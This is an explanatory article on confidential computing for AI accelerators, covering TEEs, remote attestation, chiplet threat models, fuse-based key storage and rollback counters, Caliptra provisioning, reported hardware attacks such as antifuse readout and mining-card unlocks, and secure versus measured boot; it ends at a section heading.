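# Trusted execution and remote attestation in AI accelerators and multi-chiplet packages

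## Background: what the hardware protects, and from whom

Trusted execution and remote attestation are two hardware techniques for running software on a computer that someone else controls. Trusted execution protects the software's code and data from the rest of the machine and from the people who administer it. Remote attestation gives signed evidence of which hardware and software are running to someone elsewhere, who can then decide whether to trust them. Processor makers developed both techniques first for CPUs and later for accelerators, the GPUs, TPUs and NPUs that do AI arithmetic. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version for GPUs with its Hopper generation, and the feature became generally available on the H100 in June 2024.

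### A confidential model on a rented machine

Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to run it on a rented GPU. The weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned, are the company's main asset, and the company cannot inspect the machine. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), the provider reports the GPU's model name, region and price, and the tenant must work out whether the physical chip is the one advertised. So the company uploads the weights encrypted and withholds the decryption key until it has proof that the key will go to a genuine accelerator that is in its protected mode and running known software.

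The key goto a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose code and data the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. On an ordinary computer, the operating system's kernel can read and change every program running above it, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several virtual machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines a TEE as an environment in which even the kernel and hypervisor can neither inspect the computation nor tamper with it.

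In a data centre, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a virtual machine whose memory the hypervisor cannot read or alter. The CPU gives each CVM its own temporary key, and the memory controller encrypts data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back. NVIDIA's GPUs cannot offer confidential computing alone. The GPU must join a CVM on a CPU with a feature such as Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), and the GPU and CVM then form one protected domain.

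The root of trust is the hardware and fixed code that everyone must trust without checking, because every other check starts from it. In an NVIDIA GPU, it protects a device identity key, which is a private key unique to that chip. Starting from the root of trust, each layer of firmware authenticates the next before handing over control.

While the firmware loads, the chip takes measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of firmware or configuration, a short value that changes if even one bit of the input changes. Two uncompromised machines with the same firmware and settings produce the same measurements, so a remote user can compare a machine's measurements with a published list of expected values.

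The attestation report combines those measurements with the device's identity. The chip signs the report with an attestation key, which the device identity key certifies. It produces each report in response to a new challenge from the verifier, so an operator cannot replay an old report from a time when the machine would have passed verification.

The verifier, a program or service that the company chooses to rely on, checks the report. It follows the signatures back to the manufacturer and compares the measurements with the vendor's signed list of acceptable values, called reference values. If both checks pass, the company sends its key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. Otherwise, the company withholds the key, and the operator has only an encrypted file that it cannot read.

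From then on, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the arrangement protects the weights, prompts, intermediate results and generated text on the CPU, on the link to the GPU, in GPU memory and on the links between GPUs. The links are encrypted, while the GPU's own memory relies on access control. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the weights sit in that memory as plaintext, since the GPU reads them on every pass through the model and encrypting each access would slow the GPU too much. Sealing the memory inside the same package as the processor also helps keep a thief from reaching the plaintext.

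### Why one accelerator is several pieces of silicon

A chip factory prints circuits by exposing a wafer to light one rectangle at a time. The largest possible rectangle is about 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, according to the technology blog youngju.dev (2026). NVIDIA's H100 already measured about 814 square millimetres, so its successor, Blackwell, joined two dies of nearly the maximum size. Cost is another reason to split a chip, because defects fall at random across a wafer and a large die is more likely to contain one. WikiChip notes that designers once split only chips that exceeded the exposure limit, but now also split chips that would fit, so that a larger share of the dies work.

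Current AI accelerators combine several dies in one package. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has two dies, each about as large as a single lithography exposure allows, joined by a high-speed link. It has up to 288 gigabytes of memory in twelve-layer stacks, and SemiAnalysis reports that its input and output are on separate chiplets. AMD's MI300X has more parts. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* lists up to eight compute chiplets stacked on four input/output dies, beside eight stacks of memory, all above a silicon interposer (the layer that wires the pieces together).

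On a single die, the wires between an arithmetic unit and the memory controller are buried in one piece of silicon designed by one team. If the design is split across several dies, that path can cross a link where somebody could listen or inject messages, and each die needs a way to check that the right part is at the other end. There are also more settings to get right. Registers have to determine which die answers for which range of memory addresses, which dies may read or write there, and whether the test ports on each die are closed. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) reviews a protective design in which an access rule consists of the requester's identity, a base address, an address mask and a set of permissions. A wrong mask would open memory that the designer meant to close, even if all the firmware were genuine.

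Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, go further and argue that established TEEs such as Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone do not extend their protection across chiplet boundaries at all. This is a serious objection for a package assembled from several companies' parts, where the TEE is in one chiplet and has no established trust relationship with the others. The objection is weaker when one vendor designs every compute die and can treat the package as a single device.

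### Settings that decide how the protection works

Security depends on both genuine firmware and the correct configuration of the debug locks, confidential mode, minimum firmware version, and memory routing. These settings receive their values at different times, and the timing determines who can interfere with them.

Some of the protected values are fixed in manufacture. The clearest example is the device identity key, which NVIDIA burns into fuses on the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, only one security processor on the chip can read it. An operator cannot change the key, but no one can replace it if it leaks, and the chip has no other identity to use.

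Others are stored between boots. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the choice of confidential mode can be stored in an EEPROM, a small rewritable memory chip attached to the GPU, and takes effect at the next reset. Whoever runs the host can rewrite this setting or the firmware image, or restore an older firmware version that the vendor signed and later found faulty. The tenant's protection here is the measurement, which should show any change the operator makes to the setting.

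The remaining settings are lost at reset and programmed again at each boot. They include the session keys that the CPU and GPU agree on, the firewall that blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers, and the boundary of the protected region of GPU memory. These settings are only as trustworthy as the firmware that writes them. A measurement taken before that firmware runs identifies the code but does not directly show which settings it wrote.

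In full confidential mode, an NVIDIA GPU disables its performance counters because their readings could help someone infer what the device is computing. NVIDIA's development mode keeps all the encryption but turns the counters back on (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). A tenant who learned only that encryption was active could not tell which mode the GPU was in.

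### Three adversaries

Whether these protections suffice depends on the attacker. Most cases in the literature involve one of three types of adversary, which differ in what they can access.

A cloud operator with software control runs everything outside the TEE: the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the management controller used for remote server access. This operator can load different firmware onto the GPU, reassign it to another virtual machine, or record and alter the traffic between CPU and GPU. It could also connect the tenant to an emulated GPU instead of a real one. The adversary could also be a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, since either has the same powers.

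An owner with physical possession can open the case and probe the memory bus, substitute memory modules, or connect to debug ports, according to *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters. *C8s* trusts the party that holds the hardware but not the party that runs the hypervisor, though in large clouds these are usually the same company. The separation is reasonable if one fears a rogue employee at a keyboard more than a decision by the company, but an attacker can combine the two roles. The TEE.fail attack of October 2025, for example, used a memory interposer (a small device between a memory module and its socket) and also needed control of the operating system's kernel.

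A malicious chiplet supplier acts before the tenant or the cloud has the machine, by hiding a circuit in a part that somebody else then builds into a package. According to Williams and colleagues, that part could snoop on, forge, modify or divert its neighbours' traffic, or sit in the middle of it. It could also abuse cache coherence, the messages by which cores keep a consistent view of shared memory, which work beneath the operating system and do not enforce its memory permissions. Knechtel and colleagues see AI workloads as an attractive target because moving weights and activations produces large and highly predictable traffic, from which a hostile chiplet might reconstruct a model's architecture or steal its weights. *AuthenTree* (2025) also counts as potential attackers counterfeiters, factories that make more parts than the customer ordered, packaging plants, and even the company that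 assembles the whole.

Of the three adversaries, the chiplet supplier has the least evidence behind it. Williams and colleagues say that one vendor designs nearly all the chiplets in existing packages and a second manufactures them, and they are concerned with a market they expect soon. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) notes that earlier work analysed the threat without demonstrating a side-channel attack in which one chiplet spies on another in the same package. This adversary is mostly a reason to design today's accelerators carefully, but it would be an everyday concern for a future package with parts from five companies.

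### What vendors include and exclude

In NVIDIA's published threat model, Nertney and Mandakolathur include software attacks, basic physical attacks, rollback to older software, attacks on the cryptography, and replay of old data. They exclude denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks".

The design does not guarantee availability, because whoever controls the power supply can switch the machine off, and no cryptography can prevent that. It does guarantee that switching the machine off will not expose the tenant's secrets, since the keys are temporary and disappear when the virtual machine ends or the GPU resets.

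Gu and colleagues class removing the package's covering to probe the internal wiring or the stacked memory as a sophisticated physical attack. They consider it difficult and very likely to ruin the chip. The weights are unencrypted in GPU memory, so their protection from this attack depends on that judgement being correct.

NVIDIA's stated goals cover some "basic" physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude. One goal is that devices inserted on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code. NVIDIA is partly responsible for protecting PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU, and its GPUs encrypt what they send over it. But protecting DDR memory is up to the CPU maker. After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) repeated that its protection does not cover such attacks on the memory bus. AMD takes the same position and plans no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the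 state of permissionless TEEs*. NVIDIA's goal therefore depends on a protection that the CPU makers decline to promise, which a tenant would not learn from the GPU's documentation alone.

People disagree about whether it is legitimate to exclude physical attacks. Allen and colleagues define a TEE as a defence against software, which leaves the cloud provider responsible for guarding the hardware. In their view, a confidential cloud service is therefore a joint product of the chip maker and the data centre. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, acknowledges that the recent attacks need physical access but argues that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

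Much of the disagreement over excluding physical attacks comes from having different tenants in mind. The exclusion matters little to a hospital that rents from a large cloud and worries about a breached hypervisor, because the racks are in a guarded building. But a company that rents from strangers through an online marketplace loses nearly all the protection it needed, since those strangers control the hardware. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) addresses this second case. It places no trust in infrastructure providers and aims to keep GPU memory and model weights from them, yet it assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's mechanisms enforce isolation correctly. The providers have physical possession of the machines, and the design can guarantee no more than the chip makers do. Academic designs often exclude physical attacks too. *PAL*M* (2026),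 which attests properties of large generative models, puts both bus attacks and the physical swapping of GPUs out of scope.

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) considers two remedies. An independent body could certify where the hardware is located and that nobody has tampered with it, with sensors to detect intrusion. Alternatively, the chip makers could extend their threat model to physical attacks, though the paper describes this as more demanding.

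The lists of enemies omit both the chiplet supplier and the processor's manufacturer. NVIDIA's published scope does not include a hostile die inside the package, and every one of these designs trusts the manufacturer. Allen and colleagues point out that an attestation protocol would not stop a manufacturer that colluded with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake TEE. The company in the opening example could then send its key to the fake TEE and see every check pass, though the fake attestations would not by themselves decrypt a TEE already running elsewhere.

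### How complete the designs are

NVIDIA's documents describe one product line. Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed the field as a whole in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), which they presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. They analysed 51 accelerator TEE designs from leading conferences and industry. The oldest dates from 2018, and 41 have appeared since 2022.

Wang and colleagues sort the designs by where the controlling logic sits:

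| Type | Designs | Where control sits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-side | 16 | Privileged software or firmware on the CPU | Honeycomb, for GPUs in AMD machines |
| Accelerator-side | 31 | The accelerator, its board, or a security device on the link | NVIDIA H100 |
| Mixed | 4 | Both ends, in cooperation | Intel TDX Connect |

The choice depends on what a builder can change. A cloud company that buys finished GPUs cannot redesign them, so Wang and colleagues recommend host-side control, which the company can also update with software patches. An accelerator maker can put the controller and the encryption circuits into its own silicon. The mixed type suits firms that design both the host and the accelerator. Three of its four members are industry designs, from Arm, AMD and Intel, which suggests that commercial CPU makers are moving toward this type even though academic work mostly has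 not.

Across all types, 42 of the 51 designs rely on a TEE in the CPU, so the gap over DDR memory is a general problem. Even if an accelerator guards its own memory perfectly, the weights and the decryption key usually pass through the CVM first, and an attacker who breaks the CVM doesn't need to attack the accelerator. Physical attackers also get little attention in the designs. By the survey's count, missing memory encryption leaves 30 of the 51 open to some kind of attack, although stacked memory inside the package faces only minimal physical threats.

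Wang and colleagues found 44 different accelerator devices across the 51 designs, and 34 of those devices had no attestation. Research teams had themselves added at least basic parts of it to seven more, mostly reprogrammable chips. Only three vendors, Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA, had deployed a complete attestation mechanism, each on specific products.

These figures describe the devices researchers used, some only in simulation, rather than what a cloud customer can rent. Eighteen of the 34 are NVIDIA products, including gaming cards that predate the idea of an accelerator TEE. The count shows that most published designs for protecting accelerators were built on devices that could not prove their own identity, so an essential part of the scheme remained an assumption. It does not show that most AI computing today runs on hardware without attestation.

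The survey links each missing part to an attack. If the accelerator has no hardware root of trust, or no one vouches for its keys, an attacker can emulate the accelerator or replace one of its components. If measurements are not recorded, or there are no reference values to compare them with, an attacker can bypass the boot checks and run altered code inside the TEE. In both cases, the isolation may work as designed but protect the wrong device or program.

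Tenants of cheaper hardware already do without hardware attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* offers them a partial substitute, which recognises a particular GPU by tiny differences in the timing of its circuits. This can help show that a job has not moved to another chip, but it is not meant to prove that the firmware is sound or to protect secrets. The paper describes hardware attestation as the stronger tool wherever a device has it. More devices may soon have it, as AMD, whose two GPUs in the survey had no attestation, plans to build an open-source root of trust called Caliptra into future products.

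## Storing keys and security settings in the chip

An accelerator must keep its identity key, debug locks and minimum firmware version somewhere while the power is off. Designers have four main options, which differ in who can change a value and whether anyone can restore an old one.

| Storage | Who can write it | Who can read it | Effect of a reset | Can someone restore an old value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
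| Fuses and other one-time-programmable (OTP) memory | The factory and, for some fields, the owner | Dedicated hardware for secrets; firmware for most settings | None | No, because nothing can clear a burned bit |
| Physically unclonable function (PUF) | Nobody; manufacturing variation sets the value | Key-handling circuits on the chip | The chip regenerates the value at power-up | No earlier value exists |
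| External flash or EEPROM | The host, or anyone who can reach the memory chip | The same parties, unless the contents are ciphertext | None | Yes, unless the processor checks a version counter |
| Sealed storage | Software running in the approved state | Software in that same state | The ciphertext remains, but the key returns only if the measurements match | Yes, unless the software also checks a counter |

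A fuse is a tiny conducting link that a programming current permanently breaks. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and a programming voltage creates a permanent conducting path through it. In both cases, a bit normally starts at 0 and can be changed to 1, but not back. Anyone with programming access can still burn more bits in a field that has already been programmed. Manufacturers use this to destroy a secret when they retire a chip, by burning the whole field to ones.

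A PUF turns small differences between supposedly identical circuits into a key. In one common type, memory cells settle to 0 or 1 at power-up according to slight mismatches between their transistors, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. The key does not exist while the power is off, so it cannot be read then. A few cells settle differently each time, so the chip needs correction data to produce the same key on every boot. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for the open-source root of trust that AMD plans to adopt, allows a chip to load this data from outside, either from flash or from the server's management controller, if it also measures the data. The specification lists the security impact of loading the data this way as still under analysis.

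External flash is cheap and rewritable, so it usually holds the firmware itself, including any older signed version that an operator copies back.

Sealed storage encrypts data under a key that is available only when the machine is in one measured state. If somebody boots altered firmware, the measurements change and the data stays locked. Caliptra leaves sealing to a separate device, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM, a security chip on the motherboard). Software seals a secret to that device, which releases it only if Caliptra can produce a particular key.

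That key depends on the machine's whole update history since power-on, so it can change at the next restart even if the microcode does not. Suppose a processor boots microcode A and then updates to B and C without restarting. Its history is A, B, C. After a power cycle it boots C directly, so its history is just C. Caliptra then derives a different key, and the TPM will not release the secret. To avoid this, software has Caliptra compute the key for a history of C alone before the restart, and reseals the secret to that key. Caliptra cannot do this for a different version of its own firmware, because one version has no access to the secret from which another derives its keys. The operator therefore has to update Caliptra first and reseal afterwards.

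Sealing also doesn't ensure freshness. An operator who saved yesterday's ciphertext can put it back on the disk, and the approved software will still decrypt it. This is harmless for model weights that never change, but it matters for a list of revoked users or a count of how many times somebody has run the model.

### How a chip gets its identity in the factory

Before a chip can prove its identity, the manufacturer has to give it a secret, certify the matching public key, and close the test ports that could expose the secret. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* sets out the sequence for chips that use the full Caliptra security subsystem. The main control is the lifecycle state, a record in fuses of the stage of life the chip has reached. This state can only move forward, and it determines how much access a tester has through the factory test circuits and through JTAG,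 a standard port for controlling a processor and reading its memory.

1. **Open the chip for testing.** A new chip has every fuse at zero, and only its lifecycle controller responds on the JTAG port. The tester presents an unlock token, a kind of password, to enter a test state in which the processors and test circuits are accessible. Since this token is part of the circuit design, it is the same for every chip of that design.
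2. **Test it and burn the tokens for later steps.** The tester checks that the silicon works and burns the tokens that will authorise later changes of state.
3. **Move to the manufacturing state.** This shuts off the factory test circuits and direct debugging of the processors.
4. **Create the device secret.** The chip can generate the secret with its own random number generator, the factory can inject one from outside, or the chip can mix the two. The tester also burns hashes of the public keys that will check firmware signatures.
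5. **Certify the public key.** The chip derives its identity key pair from the secret and outputs a request for a certificate, with a code that authenticates the request. A hardware security module, which is a hardened computer that holds the manufacturer's signing key, checks the code and signs the certificate.
6. **Move to the production state.** Ordinary JTAG access shrinks to the lifecycle controller again, and the factory test circuits stay off.

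The order matters because anyone on the test floor could try to read out a secret that the factory burned while the test circuits were open. The tester also locks groups of fuses along the way by writing a digest (a hash of the group's contents) for each group. The controller then accepts no further changes to that group.

The authentication code in step 5 closes a gap in an earlier version, Caliptra 1.0. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that with that version alone, someone between the chip and the certificate authority could submit a request for their own key and receive a genuine certificate for a fake device. Later checks would not reveal the fraud, because every signature would trace back to the manufacturer.

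Step 4 has a similar weakness if the secret comes from outside the chip, because the equipment that injects it could keep a copy or load the same secret into many chips. Generating the secret on the chip avoids handing it to that equipment, but the buyer still has to trust that the manufacturer built the generator honestly.

When a production chip fails, engineers may need to reopen its debug port, so the lifecycle has to protect the chip's secrets even from the manufacturer's own repair staff. On Caliptra, opening the port makes the hardware clear its keys and switch to well-known debug values. The chip then needs a full power cycle before it can use its real identity again.

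### What Caliptra keeps in its fuses

Caliptra is useful as an example because its design is public, down to individual fuses. It comes from a consortium whose contributors include engineers at AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. These are the main security fields in the specification's fuse map:

| Field | Bits | Which code can read it | When someone burns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device secret seed, in obfuscated form | 512 | Boot ROM | Manufacture |
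| Owner's added randomness, in obfuscated form | 256 | Boot ROM | After delivery |
| Hash of the vendor's firmware-signing keys | 384 | Boot ROM and later firmware | Manufacture |
| Hash of the owner's firmware-signing keys | 384 | Boot ROM and later firmware | After delivery |
| List of revoked vendor ECDSA keys | 4 | Boot ROM and later firmware | After delivery |
| Minimum firmware version | 128 | Boot ROM and later firmware | After delivery |
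| Switch that disables rollback protection | 1 | Boot ROM and later firmware | Manufacture or after delivery |
| Lifecycle state, on some configurations | 2 | Boot ROM and later firmware | Manufacture |

The fuses hold the device secret as ciphertext. At a cold boot, the hardware reads the ciphertext and decrypts it with an obfuscation key that only the hardware can access. It derives the chip's identity from the decrypted secret, then immediately erases that secret. Boot code never has access to the plaintext and instead gets a handle, a reference that lets it have the hardware use a key without reading the key itself.

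How much protection the encryption adds depends on where the obfuscation key comes from. The key can be a constant in the circuit design, identical in every chip of that class, or it can come from a physically unclonable function (PUF) and differ in each chip. CHIPS Alliance prefers the PUF. It advises treating any secret built into the design as having little value, and none after several quarters, because an attacker can take one chip apart to find it and nobody will notice one missing chip. An attacker who found a shared key this way could use it to decrypt the fuses of every other chip in the class, whereas a key derived from a PUF would work only on the chip it came from.

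To guard against theft of the device secret before delivery, the buyer can burn new random bits into the chip on receiving it. Caliptra then derives a second identity from both the device secret and the new bits. Someone who copied the device secret while the chip was in a warehouse cannot derive this identity because they don't have the new bits.

The buyer still has to register the new identity securely. A thief with the factory secret can certify a forged identity, so the factory certificate alone is not sufficient evidence. There is also little room for repeat use. The specification provides two 16-byte slots, while the newer provisioning guide divides the same 32 bytes among four fields, and a second-hand buyer may find them all full. The new identity does not help a tenant who distrusts the owner, because the owner chooses and registers it.

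During boot, the chip copies its fuse values into registers that other circuits read, then locks those registers against further writes. An attacker who disturbs the copying could give the chip a wrong setting without altering any fuses. CHIPS Alliance lists this kind of interference, called glitching or fault injection, as a threat to the version fields, the debug state and the firmware-signing keys. Its countermeasures include checking values for errors before using them and monitoring the chip's electrical environment. For chips that need US government certification of their cryptography, CHIPS Alliance also requires that dedicated hardware copy the most sensitive fields, so that ordinary boot code never handles them.

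### NVIDIA's split between fuses and EEPROM

An NVIDIA Hopper GPU stores its identity key in fuses. The key is for 384-bit elliptic-curve signatures, and NVIDIA keeps the public half to make the device's certificate. Gu and colleagues describe an attached EEPROM that can store the GPU's confidential-mode setting. For the later Blackwell generation, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a signing key that the company fuses into the chip during manufacture and never exposes to software, firmware or the host.

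The confidential mode has to be changeable because a cloud provider may rent the same GPU to a confidential tenant and later to an ordinary one. The host requests a mode through the PCIe link or the management controller, then resets the GPU to apply it. During startup, the GPU's firmware wipes the GPU's memory and sets up its firewall before enabling PCIe.

So the host chooses the mode, even though the mode is meant to keep the host out. This is acceptable only if the tenant can find out which mode the host has put the GPU in. The tenant cannot tell from the mode stored in the EEPROM, because after a change the GPU keeps running in the old mode until the next reset. Checking the firmware's signature doesn't help either, because the same genuine firmware supports all the modes.

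A host could give a tenant a GPU in development mode. According to NVIDIA's description of the H100, this mode follows the same workflow as full confidential mode but with "security protections disabled", so the tenant's programs would run as expected. The tenant can detect this only if the GPU records the mode it booted into and includes that record in the signed attestation report.

Permanent settings must also be measured because a remote tenant cannot inspect the chip's fuses. Caliptra's boot code measures the lifecycle state, the debug lock, the setting that disables rollback protection, the version counters and the hashes of the accepted signing keys. It also uses the security state to help derive the keys that later sign evidence. A chip with its debug port open therefore cannot produce the same keys as a locked one, and its certificate carries a flag for debug mode.

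### Counting firmware versions in fuses

A fuse counter stops the operator from going back to old, flawed firmware. The vendor puts a security version number in the signed part of each firmware file and raises it only when earlier releases have become unsafe. The chip compares that number with the minimum stored in its fuses.

Suppose the vendor finds a serious flaw in all firmware with security version 5 and publishes a fix with version 6. The chip's counter stands at 5, so five of its bits are ones. The owner installs the fix, checks that it works, and burns a sixth bit:

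- Version 5 has a valid signature, but 5 is less than 6, so the chip will not boot it.
- Version 6 boots, because it meets the minimum.
- Version 7 also boots, and the counter stays at 6 until somebody burns another bit.

Even after a fix is published, an attacker can reinstall version 5, and the chip will accept it until the owner burns the sixth bit. Owners have a reason to wait, because once they burn the bit they can't return to version 5 if version 6 has a fault of its own. CHIPS Alliance wants Caliptra to support both strict rollback protection and a return to earlier firmware, and regards this as critical for the largest cloud companies.

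The counter uses one bit per step because a burned fuse bit cannot be cleared. Ordinary binary counting requires clearing bits, such as when going from 1 to 2 changes 01 to 10. With one bit per step, each increase only burns another bit, but the counter has a much smaller range. A 64-bit binary number could count past 18 quintillion, while a 64-bit fuse counter can raise the minimum only 64 times, from 0 to 64. That would last five years and four months at one revocation a month, or sixteen years at four a year.

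Counter sizes vary between chips. Caliptra requires room for at least 64 steps, and its reference map sets aside 128 bits for the firmware counter. A security controller in Microchip's *Holding Registers* has a 255-bit rollback counter and a 15-bit lifecycle counter. A counter may have fewer usable steps than bits, because chip makers often store several copies of a bit in case one fuse fails. A 64-bit field that stored each step three times would have only 21 steps. CHIPS Alliance has met this problem with a 32-bit list of revoked keys, which redundant encoding would cut to 16 entries or fewer.

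The counter is useful because it cannot be reversed. But this also means that anyone able to burn the remaining bits could permanently stop the chip from booting, by raising the minimum above any version the vendor had published. CHIPS Alliance therefore requires chip makers to authorise any burning of fuses after delivery.

The one-bit switch that disables rollback protection exists for companies that manage firmware versions with a separate security chip. Rollback protection stays on while the fuse is intact, and burning the fuse turns the protection off permanently. OTP memory's one-way nature cannot defend this setting, because an attacker would want to burn the fuse, which the memory allows. In the reference map, the switch belongs to a group of fuses that the factory programs and can then lock. Caliptra also reports the effective minimum version as 0 when the switch is set, so a verifier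 can see the result.

### Reading secrets out of the silicon

*Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) showed that data can be recovered from a widely used antifuse memory block with a focused ion beam, an instrument that chip laboratories already use to diagnose faulty circuits. Vendors have long sold antifuse memory as a "high security" place for keys, on the grounds that reading it from the silicon is much harder than reading flash. The attack showed that this reputation was undeserved, because it depended on the false assumption that a programmed bit leaves no trace detectable with such an instrument.

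Researchers at the security firm IOActive attacked the RP2350, a small Raspberry Pi microcontroller that stores boot keys in an antifuse block, a standard design from Synopsys. IOActive's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025) estimates that an attacker with the chip and the right equipment could extract the block's contents as plaintext within days.

According to IOActive, the simplest version of the attack recovers only the logical OR of two neighbouring rows, so each result shows whether at least one of two bits is a one. If the bits are random, a quarter of the pairs give 0, which reveals both bits. The other three quarters give 1, which leaves three equally likely combinations, or about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is about 1.19 bits per pair, so a random 256-bit key spread over two neighbouring rows would still have about 152 unknown bits, far too many to guess. But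 if the key's neighbouring row is all zeros, the attacker gets the full key. The memory layout can therefore affect whether this version of the attack succeeds.

This result comes from the RP2350, a cheap chip made on an old 40-nanometre process, and does not show that the attack would work on an H100. AI accelerators have far smaller features and many more layers of metal. Still, the result removes a general argument for trusting OTP memory, and it supports Caliptra's decision to encrypt the secret before storing it. An attacker who read Caliptra's fuses this way would get ciphertext and would still need the obfuscation key to decrypt it.

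CHIPS Alliance also wants the fuses shielded well enough that reading them ruins the chip. It reasons that a thief in the supply chain would then have a dead part and would have to slip a counterfeit into the shipment to profit from the stolen secret. This works when the victim is a buyer expecting a working chip, but it is weaker when the attacker owns the chip. Someone who rents out accelerators to strangers could sacrifice one, keep its identity key, and use the key to sign reports for a fake device. The tenant would never see the dead chip, and the attack would cost about one accelerator plus laboratory time.

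An attacker can defeat a chip's locks without reading a key. *Security through Transparency* describes five attacks on a locked-down RP2350, all using fault injection. The attacks re-enabled processor cores and debug ports that the owner had disabled, and ran unverified firmware, even though the chip had dedicated countermeasures against such faults. The stored settings were still correct, but the chip did not always act on them.

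### The restored mining card

NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, a card sold for cryptocurrency mining in 2021, shows the same problem in a data-centre GPU. It contains the GA100 chip used in the A100 accelerator, but with most of its features turned off. Buyers could use only 8 or 10 gigabytes of its memory. The review *All GB/s without FLOPS* measured 0.39 trillion operations per second on the multiply-and-add instruction that most 32-bit software relies on, slower than a GPU from fifteen years earlier.

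In *FACEB13D exploit*, a September 2026 talk at a hacker conference in Darmstadt, Krohn (2026) announced the recovery of 64 gigabytes of memory on a mining card and its full computing speed of 200 trillion operations per second. The restriction that failed was in NVIDIA's signed firmware. Krohn's group had loaded the card's firmware onto an engineering sample of the A100 and found that the sample then had the same limits. They concluded that the limits on compute and memory came from firmware rather than from fuses or defects in the chip.

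Benchmarks that a user posted on NVIDIA's developer forum that July, in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, suggest that a software unlock recovered only part of the cards' performance. On eight cards with 64 gigabytes of memory each, 32-bit arithmetic ran at 12.6 trillion operations per second, about 32 times the locked speed. Arithmetic on 8-bit integers was still restricted, running 3.7 times slower than 16-bit arithmetic, whereas on an A100 it runs twice as fast.

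Krohn's conclusion was incomplete. On 10 November, Kate (2026) reported in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* that burning new fuses on the same model restored 80 gigabytes of memory. The change also restored fast links to other GPUs and to the host, and enabled 120 to 126 compute units, depending on the card, compared with 108 on a retail A100. Kate measured the modified card as about 1.2 times faster than an A100, although Amir (2026) cautions in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that the comparison rests on a single benchmark.

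Both the firmware and the fuses therefore limited the card. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a reversible software patch makes 64 gigabytes of memory available, while the last 16 gigabytes and the extra compute units need a permanent change to the hardware. Krohn's test had shown that firmware was enough to impose the restrictions, but it could not rule out that the mining card's fuses also imposed some, because the A100 sample had different fuses.

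Krohn and Kate regained memory, arithmetic and connections, but neither result involved stealing an identity key. The GA100 also predates NVIDIA's on-chip root of trust and measured boot, which arrived with Hopper, so the card had no attestation to defeat. But the GA100 is an Ampere chip, and NVIDIA lists countermeasures against fault injection among the features it added in the Turing and Ampere generations. Those countermeasures did not stop a card's owner from burning fuses that NVIDIA had meant to leave unburned. A later chip that relied on an unburned fuse to keep a debug port closed or rollback protection on would need stronger control over who can burn it.

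## Booting the chip and measuring its firmware and settings

The GA100 chip in the restored mining card came from a generation that checked its firmware's signatures at boot (secure boot) but could not yet fully prove to a remote user what it had loaded (measured boot). NVIDIA says its GPUs have authenticated their boot firmware since the Volta generation.

In secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next stage's code and does not start that code if the signature is wrong or the vendor has revoked it. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next stage's code before starting it and saves the hash, which the chip later signs for a verifier. NVIDIA's patent application *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection* (2023) describes a GPU that does both.

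The saved hashes have to survive whatever code runs afterwards, so chips keep them in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. The hardware clears a register only at reset. To add a measurement m to a register that holds r, it replaces r with H(r, m), where H is a hash function. If a chip measures hostile firmware and then runs it, the firmware can add measurements, but it cannot bring the register back to the value of a clean boot, because it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash.

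### Why a chip needs both

Secure boot alone gives a remote tenant too little information. Two H100s can both start without an error while one runs current firmware in full confidential mode and the other runs an older signed version in development mode. Both pass every signature check, but the results never leave the machine, so the tenant cannot tell the two GPUs apart or distinguish either from an emulated one. Nertney and Mandakolathur similarly argue that, for the whole server, secure boot ends with only an assumption that the hardware vendors "did the right thing", and that attestation is needed to confirm it.

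Measured boot alone would produce an accurate record but let any code run. A tenant who saw an unknown hash would keep the model safe by withholding the decryption key, but the hostile firmware would already have run on the chip's security processors. There it could try to read the identity key or change settings that persist after a reset. Tenants who never ask for a report would get no protection.

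The record also depends on the code that takes the first measurement. Nothing earlier can measure that code, so the first stage sits in read-only memory (ROM) inside the chip.

### How DICE ties a key to what the chip booted

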